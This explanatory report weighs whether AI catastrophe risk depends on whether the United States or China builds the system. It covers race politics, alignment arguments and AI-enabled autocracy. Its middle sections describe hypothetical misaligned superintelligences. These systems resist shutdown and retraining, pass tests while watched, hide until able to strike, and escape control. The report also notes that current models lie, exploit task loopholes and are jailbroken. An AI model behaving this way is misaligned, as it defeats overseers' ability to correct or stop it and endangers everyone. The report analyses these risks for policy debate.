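# Does the risk of AI catastrophe depend on whether the United States or China builds the system?

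## The dispute and the terms it needs

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers, and some of these companies' executives, warn that a future system could kill or overpower humanity. People who take that warning seriously disagree about whether it matters which country builds the system. Some say the danger would be the same either way. Others say an American system would be less dangerous, or at least preferable, so the United States must build it first.

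Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a blunt case for an American system on 10 September 2026. He told Politico that if there are killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* uses this wording; other outlets differ by a word or two. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said much the same in 2025 to Elon Musk, who had just estimated a 20% chance that robots would annihilate humanity within a decade.

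He repeated it in a week of alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned two days earlier with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Cruz did not wave this away. He called AI a catastrophic risk on the talk show *The View*, according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian. When his interviewer pressed him on the robots, he gave reasons, which El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* printed in Spanish. Chinese developers set no safety limits, he said, and America is only about six months ahead. If Washington shut its industry down, China would catch up, pull far ahead and leave Americans without the tools to defend themselves. He ended by asking for a balance. (El Destape's opening line has Cruz preferring that humanity *end* at American hands, which goes further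 than the words it quotes.)

The obvious objection is that people killed by a machine gain nothing from its having been built in California. The political writer Mike Nellis made a different objection the next day. In *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026), he rejected the "if" in Cruz's sentence, arguing that nobody has to build them. Cruz's answer to that argument appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, where he said that AI is coming "whether you like it or not" and that the only question is which nation wins.

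### Three questions inside one claim

The thought behind the retort, which this report calls the equal-risk claim, is that a risk from AI is equally serious whichever country built the system. "Equally serious" here means that the catastrophe would be just as bad and just as likely, and would come just as soon.

The answers can differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American system would be ready in 2029 and have a one in ten chance of escaping and killing everyone, while a Chinese system would be ready in 2032 and have a one in five chance. Three people could accept these numbers and still disagree. One who considers only the number of deaths will say that the country makes no difference, because either catastrophe would kill everyone. One who considers the odds will want America to build the system, and one who wants more time to prepare will prefer the Chinese schedule.

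Cruz's own reasons also address all three questions. His complaint that Chinese developers set no safety limits is about likelihood, and his six months are about timing. Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) quotes another reason he gave in June 2026: whichever country wins, "their values will suffuse AI", and he would rather have free speech than surveillance. That reason is about how bad the outcome would be, and it matters only if people survive to live under those values. Evidence for one of these reasons is not evidence for the others. For example, if Chinese companies turned out to be careless, that would not show that their system would arrive later or do more damage when it failed.

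The retort also has a gap, because not every bad outcome kills everyone. A commenter under the forum post *China won't win the AI race* lists four worries: catastrophic misuse, the entrenchment of power, a gradual loss of human influence, and extinction. Extinction is the same whoever causes it, but how bad a permanent dictatorship would be plausibly depends on who the dictator is. In this report, "catastrophe" therefore means an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, including one that leaves survivors.

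### The systems and the ways they could fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as matching the most competent humans, while the Common Dreams news report *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) defines it as matching a typical human. Two people can therefore agree on what current systems do but disagree about whether AGI exists.

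Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Politicians use the word more loosely. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their definition, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, so the ban would also cover much of what other people call AGI.

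Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not necessarily lead to loss of control, since people can switch off a misaligned system while it is still too weak to prevent it.

Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI that obeys them. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) recounts an example that Anthropic reported on the day of Cruz's interview. Foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used the company's American-built Claude models for hacking, surveillance and fraud.

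The term "killer robots" blurs this distinction because it can mean either a weapon that kills on its government's orders or a robot that is no longer under anyone's control. People within range of a weapon have good reason to care which government controls it. Cruz's exchange with Musk was about machines annihilating humanity, which sounds like loss of control, but his 2026 comments about lacking the tools to defend America fit a weapon better. The claim that the risk is equal whichever country builds the system looks much stronger for loss of control than for weapons.

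An AI system's origin is the country people say it comes from, by default its developer's home country. A lead is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. A race argument is any argument that a country must develop AI fast because a rival will otherwise develop it first.

Race arguments are strongest if AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won that ground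 war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

Iraq, however, had no nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner's comparison applies to China only if superintelligence can also neutralise a nuclear arsenal, for example by finding submarines or building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that it could, because the other side would take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

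AI capability also crosses borders in at least two ways. One is through open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chinese developers distill American systems, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares the result to a speedboat towing a water-skier, who slows down when the boat does (an analogy repeated in Business Standard).

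### Three meanings of speed

People on both sides of the dispute say that AI is moving fast, but they can mean different things by it. Often they mean that dangerous AI will arrive soon. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimates gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have moved earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

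Speed can also mean the pace at which AI improves itself after that date. An AI that does AI research could help build a better successor, which would do better research. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 survey thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics point out that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

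Catastrophes also differ in how long they take to unfold. A nuclear launch set off by an AI would kill within hours. An engineered pathogen would probably need weeks or months to spread. If people gradually hand over decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back, the process could last decades, and it might be impossible to tell exactly when it became irreversible.

The arrival date of AGI, the pace of its self-improvement and the time a disaster takes to unfold can vary independently. An AGI that arrived in 2028 and improved slowly might leave years to correct mistakes, while one that arrived in 2040 and became superintelligent in a month might leave almost none. Only the arrival date determines whether a catastrophe would come as soon from one country's system as from the other's. The other two affect how likely and how bad a catastrophe is, because they determine how long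 people have to notice trouble and stop it. When Cruz says that China is six months behind, he is talking about arrival dates, not about how long a disaster such as an engineered plague would take to unfold.

### How the race came to dominate American policy

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. The Chinese companies work with far less money. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

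American fears of losing a race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. President Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, and officials increasingly came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the day China's DeepSeek released its R1 model.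 His AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

Technology companies did much to promote this story. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the companies' role, and Lu's article in Transformer covers much of the same material. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a 2024 website that told Californians that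 SB 1047, a state bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and cites it as a reason to loosen copyright law, among other requests.

All this is good evidence that companies found the race useful, but weaker evidence that they created it, since the story begins with a real Chinese plan and Lu grants that some advocates of the race are sincere. The companies also wanted different policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tighter chip controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia called such controls misguided. An argument that serves a company's interests can also be correct. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for two of the research bodies that Lu credits with shaping Biden's policy.

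The definition of winning has also changed. For Biden's officials, it meant reaching AGI before China. Some of Trump's advisers dismiss the idea that AGI is near, and David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The difference matters to anyone worried about extinction, because selling the most chips and software does not obviously require building a superintelligence.

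Trump's own version does not specify what the winner gets. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked the president whether the industry should slow down. He replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The next day he posted the line in capitals and added that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* reproduces the message. Casar disputed the slogan's premise at an assembly in Washington that month, saying, "No one can win the AI arms race."

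## AI that escapes control: does its builder's nationality matter?

Casar's remark would be literally true of a superintelligence that nobody could control. Four premises support the view that such a system would be equally dangerous from either country:

1. Nobody can yet reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend.
2. American and Chinese developers use much the same training methods.
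3. A misaligned system does not serve whoever built it.
4. Its effects would cross borders.

If all four hold, neither country's developers know how to avoid the disaster, and neither country's people escape it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, hold the most extreme version of this view. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die (full sentence quoted in LessWrong's *IABIED*, 2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues that a liberal democracy would fare no better than a dictatorship, so having the "right" people build the system first would not help.

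### Nobody can yet set a superintelligence's goals

Developers choose a training procedure that adjusts an AI system's parameters until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI's governance team. No one can read these parameters to determine with certainty why the system made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to install a chosen goal. On the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares compared the work to animal breeding, in which a breeder can know the pens and the procedure without understanding the DNA.

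Training also rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI gives the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. An AI could likewise acquire a goal that matches its developers' intentions throughout training but departs from them later, once the system gains new capabilities.

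Testing only partly helps. MIRI compares it to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. No safe test can reproduce the situation of a superintelligence with a real chance to take over. Developers usually improve their systems by fixing them after they fail, but that does not work if the first serious failure kills everyone.

Developers have not solved easier control problems either. Scher and colleagues point out that, despite developers' efforts, users can still craft inputs that make models produce forbidden material, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and ten months later it disbanded the team it had set up to find one. This is good evidence that control is unreliable today, but much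 weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill people.

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who has argued with Yudkowsky for years replies that training makes some behaviour reliable. For example, a chatbot asked what 2 + 2 is will answer four every time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that giving an AI safe goals is far harder, and the reviewer was unsure about that both before and after reading their book. MIRI answers, correctly, that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it tests for. Passing therefore proves little, but this doesn't show that the system lacks those values.

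The same reviewer complains that the book barely argues for one of its key assumptions, that a superintelligence must have long-term goals. Perhaps companies could build a vastly better ChatGPT that answers questions without having such goals. MIRI does argue for this assumption in its essay, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish has no desires in the human sense, but it changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and keeps steering towards a win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects must steer around obstacles in the same way. This seems right for an AI that runs a company or a laboratory and less obviously so for one that only answers questions, and AI companies are building both kinds.

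A different objection is that unsafe systems may not get that far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that difficulties with alignment may slow progress, because developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. But this would help only if developers could see the problem, and a system that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power would seem useful in the meantime.

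Experts disagree widely about the odds. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Whichever estimate is right, the claim that American and Chinese systems would be equally risky requires that neither country has a solution the other lacks.

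### The two countries' methods

Leading developers in both countries use deep learning, training neural networks on huge quantities of data with large numbers of specialised chips. They also use similar amounts of computation for some models. Scher and colleagues give estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Distillation may also pass some of an American model's tendencies on to a Chinese one.

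This is fairly weak evidence. The number of operations measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not what the developers rewarded, how they tested the result or what they did when it failed a test. Also, gpt-oss-120B was not OpenAI's best model. Two companies could use the same kind of network and still build systems that behave quite differently.

The premise can survive that objection in a weaker form, in which the two countries' methods may differ as long as neither includes a reliable way to set a superintelligence's goals. A discovery could overturn even this version. If an American laboratory found a way to align a superintelligence and kept it secret, an American system would be much less likely to escape control than a Chinese one. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for this, because their prediction covers only techniques like today's. Steven Adler points out in his review of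 their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they do not think alignment is impossible. MIRI says solving it could easily take several generations of researchers.

Doubts that superintelligence is near also matter here. Adler notes that the book's argument does not apply if progress tapers off before superintelligence arrives. The Argument's reviewer accepts that a general superintelligence could kill everyone, but guesses that the companies' current projects will produce systems that are superhuman in some respects and far from superhuman in others. Rendall and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but say that David Thorstad's 2025 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* may be one of the two strongest arguments against it. MIRI, by contrast, said in 2025 that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades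 away.

If the sceptics are right, today's methods are a poor guide to the ones that would matter, though that does not make an American system safer than a Chinese one. Two countries that train AI the same way in 2026 may train it differently in 2046, and one may have learned much more about control by then.

### Why a misaligned system would not serve its builder

MIRI argues that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more resources. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist people who tried to shut it down or retrain it, even if it had no survival instinct or dislike of people. If its goal were to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way would be an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

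The builders of an AI that escaped control would be the people best placed to shut it down, so they could not expect special treatment and might even be its first target. MIRI describes superintelligence as a kind of global suicide bomb, which kills its developer along with everyone else at an unpredictable time. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country with a controlled superintelligence could end what international relations scholars call anarchy among states and put itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped, it could take that place itself.

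One objection is that the builder's country could affect how bad the catastrophe was even after the builder lost control, because the system's goals might be only partly wrong. Those goals would come from training by particular people on particular material, so they might contain a garbled version of what those people wanted. An American system with a distorted respect for individual rights might leave survivors when a Chinese one did not, or the reverse.

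MIRI replies that partial success would not be enough. A superintelligence that cared about some of the things people value would be likely to sacrifice the rest, and most possible goals leave no room for people at all. Some optimists think it would keep humans around because even a superior partner can gain from trade. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. An AI with a garbled goal might still happen to spare people, but nobody has shown that an American developer's mistakes would be less harmful than a Chinese developer's, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer either.

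A misaligned system might also serve its builder very well for a while. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike. During that time the builder's country could get better weapons, new medicines and a growing economy, and its leaders could reasonably think they had won the race.

### Would the damage stay in one country?

If a superintelligence escaped control, it is hard to see how its builder's nationality could matter. MIRI asks readers to imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than humans, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would not speed up nearly as much, but such a nation could still invent far more quickly than its opponents. If a superintelligence built self-replicating factories, their heat and waste could make the planet uninhabitable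 within months. National borders would not protect people from that, and distance from the original data centre would not help either, since software can copy itself.

Jon Bateman, the podcast's host, contrasted extinction, which would benefit no country, with climate change, which might help a country like Russia a little by thawing its ports. Soares concluded that all countries share an interest in not racing to be the first to lose control.

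The premise is weaker for AI systems that are not superintelligent. Bateman suggested that an escaped AI might be more like a terrorist group or a drug cartel, which police and intelligence agencies could track and attack. Soares conceded that people might recover from some early losses of control, but he doubted that governments would respond competently. The book's reviewer in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

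An escape that people could contain might do most of its harm near where it began. A system that disabled the power grid supplying its own data centre would hurt the builder's neighbours first. An accident that killed 100 million people in China would be just as serious as one that killed 100 million in America. An American who cared only about American lives might still prefer that this kind of accident happen in China, which is the opposite of what Cruz said about killer robots.

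### A prize that could destroy its winner

People who find Yudkowsky and Soares far too pessimistic may still have to accept the narrower argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper takes no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. It starts from what supporters of a race already believe, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

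A system powerful enough to defeat every rival military could also defeat its builder's. The greater the military advantage it offers, the worse it would be to lose control of it. The US government cannot consistently tell its citizens that superintelligence would overwhelm China's armed forces and also that the American armed forces could handle it if it escaped.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the same assumption makes losing control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could copy the advances, steal them or attack the project before it finished. So a decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to improve very quickly, perhaps because AI is automating its own research. Methods that controlled last month's system might fail on this month's, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Racing makes this worse by moving money and people from control research to making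 systems more capable.

This step is weaker than the one about severity. A leader might pull ahead gradually without its rivals noticing or managing to respond, although Katzke and Futerman consider that unlikely. Their argument also applies only to people who think superintelligence would be decisive. That includes Aschenbrenner but not Sacks, whose version of winning does not require superintelligence.

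Even a government that accepts the argument might race. In an example with invented numbers from Katzke and Futerman, Washington believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens humanity. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

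The result changes if extinction is sufficiently worse than foreign rule. Suppose a Chinese project would also lose control one time in ten. Holding back then means a 2% chance of losing control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, while building means a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back is better if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Like the original example, this assumes that an American superintelligence under control would remove the Chinese threat. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere.

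Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race between the two countries is not inevitable. They model the choice as a trust dilemma with illustrative scores. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should therefore hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a similar analysis, in which the cost of losing control determines whether a moratorium is in a country's own interest. The equal-risk claim therefore matters even to purely self-interested governments. If each believed that its own superintelligence could destroy it, each would have less reason to build one and less reason to suspect the other of wanting to.

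*The Manhattan Trap* describes two other dangers. One is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent to a rival's superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. Good security could make this more likely, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to destroy it. The other danger is a coup, if the superintelligence is built and stays under control. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, and could use it to seize power. The question of who should rule with a superintelligence arises only if someone controls it.

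### Two identical training runs

Two training runs with identical code, data, chips and staff practices would be equally likely to produce a system with dangerous goals, even if one were in California and the other in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. Training is arithmetic, and it works the same way in both places.

The example assumes equal risk, so it is not evidence about any real project. It does show that being built in China or the United States cannot by itself make an AI dangerous or safe. If the country affects the likelihood of catastrophe, it must be because something else varies with the country.

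Companies in the two countries do not take identical precautions. One team might test its model for months and monitor it closely afterwards, while the other might run only a few standard checks. Oversight could matter even if the teams were equally careful, because an outside regulator might be able to stop a project that its managers wanted to continue.

American and Chinese developers might also differ in how much they rush. A team that thinks a rival is three weeks behind has a strong reason to skip a two-month test. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that America should therefore stay well ahead, since only a large lead would give democracies a margin for error. But a large lead would also give a Chinese company a margin for error, so the benefit depends on the size of the lead and how the leader uses it.

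Other differences would matter after training. If one site has poor security, thieves could copy the model and run it without the original safeguards. Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the Manhattan Project. If one developer publishes its model's parameters, it cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. If a system began to escape, one government might shut down the data centre and warn other countries within an hour, while the other might spend a week trying to assign blame before it acted.

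Small differences of this kind can add up to a large difference in risk. Suppose that both runs have a 10% chance of producing a system that tries to escape, and that one site stops nine out of ten attempts while the other stops seven. The chance of an escape is then 1% at the first site and 3% at the second, so the second project is three times as likely to end in catastrophe, although the catastrophe would be just as bad. None of the four premises rules this out, and either site could be the one in California. The argument for equal risk therefore supports equal severity once people have lost control of a superintelligence, but not equal likelihood of catastrophe.

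These differences also exist within each country. An American company's precautions may be more like those of a company in Hangzhou than those of another American company. Someone who knew everything about a project's precautions, oversight, haste, security, release policy and emergency plans would learn nothing more about its risk from its location. People rarely know all that, so they may use the country as a rough guide, but it is useful only to the extent that it correlates with those six factors.

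So a person can expect a superintelligence to kill everyone and still care which country builds it. Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025) sets extinction aside on the grounds that people who base their policy on it already agree that it matters less which country builds superintelligence first, but some of them may disagree. If someone was going to build a superintelligence, and one country's projects were three times as likely to lose control of it, people worried about extinction would have more reason than anyone to want the other country to build it first.

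Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that neither site's precautions would stop a real superintelligence, so the differences between them hardly matter. The Argument's reviewer makes a similar point by comparing humans planning to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. If every builder's risk is above 90%, the more dangerous project can be at most about 1.1 times as likely to kill everyone as the safer one. If the risk is around 10%, the more dangerous project could easily be several times as likely to do so. Even when the risk is above 90%, the choice of builder could matter, since a 9% chance of survival is nine times as good as a 1% chance.

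## AI that obeys its builder: how much does it matter who rules with it?

If an AI obeys, what it does depends on who gives the orders. A government could use the same system to design vaccines or to track every dissident in the country. The claim that the risk is equal whichever country builds the AI is weakest in this case. That claim relies heavily on the argument that a misaligned system serves nobody, which doesn't apply to an AI that obeys, and there would be survivors who had to live under whoever was in charge.

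Many people who want America to win seem to be imagining an AI that obeys its builder. A commenter in the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* reports that people who say a Chinese win would be worse mostly fear a less valuable far future under Chinese control, and don't usually mean that an American win makes an AI takeover less likely. Another commenter had seen people switch back and forth between the two arguments.

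The builder's country makes little difference to some kinds of misuse. A terrorist who tricks a model into helping design a pathogen is about as dangerous with an American model as with a Chinese one. The country matters most when a government or company controls the strongest system and can use it to rule.

### What people fear from Chinese rule

The most specific reason to fear an autocracy with obedient AI comes from Amodei, quoted in *China Derangement Syndrome*, a forum post critical of the AI race. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI that always obeyed would remove that limit on an autocrat's power.

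Obedient AI systems would also remove a limit on surveillance, because no police state has ever had enough officers to listen to every conversation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that China's government is autocratic and already "operates a high-tech surveillance state". A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* adds that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to enforce loyalty among its own members better than human officials can.

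A dictatorship with an obedient AI might never end. Dictatorships usually fall to revolts, coups, lost wars or botched successions. An obedient AI could spot plotters early and put down revolts, and it might go on following a ruler's instructions after the ruler died.

Some people think the greatest loss would be moral progress. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes began with minorities who argued with the authorities and eventually won. A government able to stop such arguments could make one decade's moral views permanent. Its subjects might be healthy and rich and still miss moral improvements that nobody has thought of yet. The worry is about the Party's system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a democracy. Anthropic concludes in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI so that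 they can shape the rules for it.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that today's repression is a good guide to how a ruler with superintelligence would behave. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt. Nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence, so that ruler would have no need for camps.

This is probably right about some repression, but fear of revolt doesn't explain all of it. A commenter in the forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the US government) notes that Xi also restricts video games and boy bands because he considers them decadent. A ruler with that motive might interfere more once nobody could resist. Even if he let people complain, that freedom would be worth less if their complaints couldn't change anything.

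Another commenter there would prefer Chinese rule because they think the Party would share AI's wealth more equally than American billionaires would, and that this matters at least 100 times as much as free speech. Someone replied that Xi has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters could demand a different economic system if AI took their jobs. Neither commenter had much evidence about how either government would behave with that much wealth, but China's record on poverty makes it hard to assume that ordinary people would be poor under the Party.

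### Would China rule anyone else?

Most of these harms would fall on people in China unless China used its AI to dominate other countries. *China Derangement Syndrome* points out that warnings about China "winning" can refer to three outcomes. China might overthrow the American government, perhaps as part of ruling the world. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system. Or the Party might simply make itself impossible to overthrow.

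Amodei's passage about obedient enforcers describes the last of these. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises him for citing China's autocracy as a reason to help the US government develop weapons, even though he concedes that "the Chinese people themselves" are the likeliest victims of AI-enabled repression. The criticism is fair when applied to an argument about self-defence, but permanent repression of 1.4 billion people would be a catastrophe even if it stayed within China. An American lead would prevent it only if Washington used that lead to overthrow the Party or force it to change, and advocates of the race seldom explain how it would do either.

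*China Derangement Syndrome* argues that China would not try to conquer the world. It says China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and spends 1.7% of GDP on its military, while the United States has more than 700 foreign bases and spends 3.4%. Commenters objected that the post does not mention Taiwan, and that a country could conquer much of the world one neighbour at a time. One listed Communist China's wars in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, although the last of those was in 1979.

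A better objection is that China has never been strong enough to do much else. A weak country has reason to behave peacefully whatever it intends to do later. The post's author partly concedes this, noting that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, but would soon have seen it dismantling European empires. Someone who commanded a superintelligence would face far fewer constraints than any past ruler, so neither country's record is a reliable guide to how its leaders would use one.

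### Who "America" would be

A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that an American system would be controlled by whoever held power at that moment, and that successful politicians tend to seek power. The commenter is objecting to people who prefer an American lead, who often imagine that democracy would be in charge.

Another reader of the same post disliked the Trump administration but expected the next one to be better, and trusted the heads of AI companies more than the Party. The post's author replied that the US government would take over any company that got close to superintelligence, just as it would have taken over private companies building the first nuclear bomb. If so, the case for preferring America depends partly on who will be president when the system is ready.

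If Washington did not take over, a company would hold the power. Amodei ranks AI companies just after authoritarian governments in his list of dangers, though he admits this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He points out that they control the data centres and have the most expertise, and that some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, almost all of the foreign policy experts who responded agreed in 2026 that AI labs were already gaining power relative to the public sector.

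In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, defenders of an American lead put most weight on America's courts, free press and regular elections. They argue that American voters could change course every few years while AI was transforming the economy, an option Chinese citizens would not have.

However, these checks also depend on people who can refuse orders. A court can restrain a president only if officials and soldiers obey its ruling. If an AI did their jobs and took orders from the president alone, the president could ignore the court. Amodei's point about autocrats who no longer need human enforcers also applies to elected leaders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rule is sensible,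 but a president or chief executive who wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to break it.

However, China is already a one-party state, so permanent one-party rule there requires only that the Party keep control. In the United States, someone would first have to seize power, and might fail. This is a good reason to expect less tyranny from an American system. How much less depends on whether Congress, the courts and the public could stop such an attempt before AI had replaced the people they rely on.

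### What people in other countries think

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* was started by a citizen of neither country who wanted to know how each system would treat foreigners. American elections help foreigners only indirectly, because they cannot vote in them.

A Russian emigrant commenting on *China Derangement Syndrome* made a similar complaint. Anthropic had said it would not allow its AI to be used for "mass domestic surveillance", which left out surveillance of people abroad. When the emigrant pointed this out, several Americans, some of them employees of AI companies, replied that foreigners should be more comfortable with American surveillance. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* describes how Washington could automate its sanctions. The United States has already sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court and the UN expert Francesca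 Albanese. An AI could do the same to anyone who opposed American policy, until people could no longer bear the consequences of opposing it.

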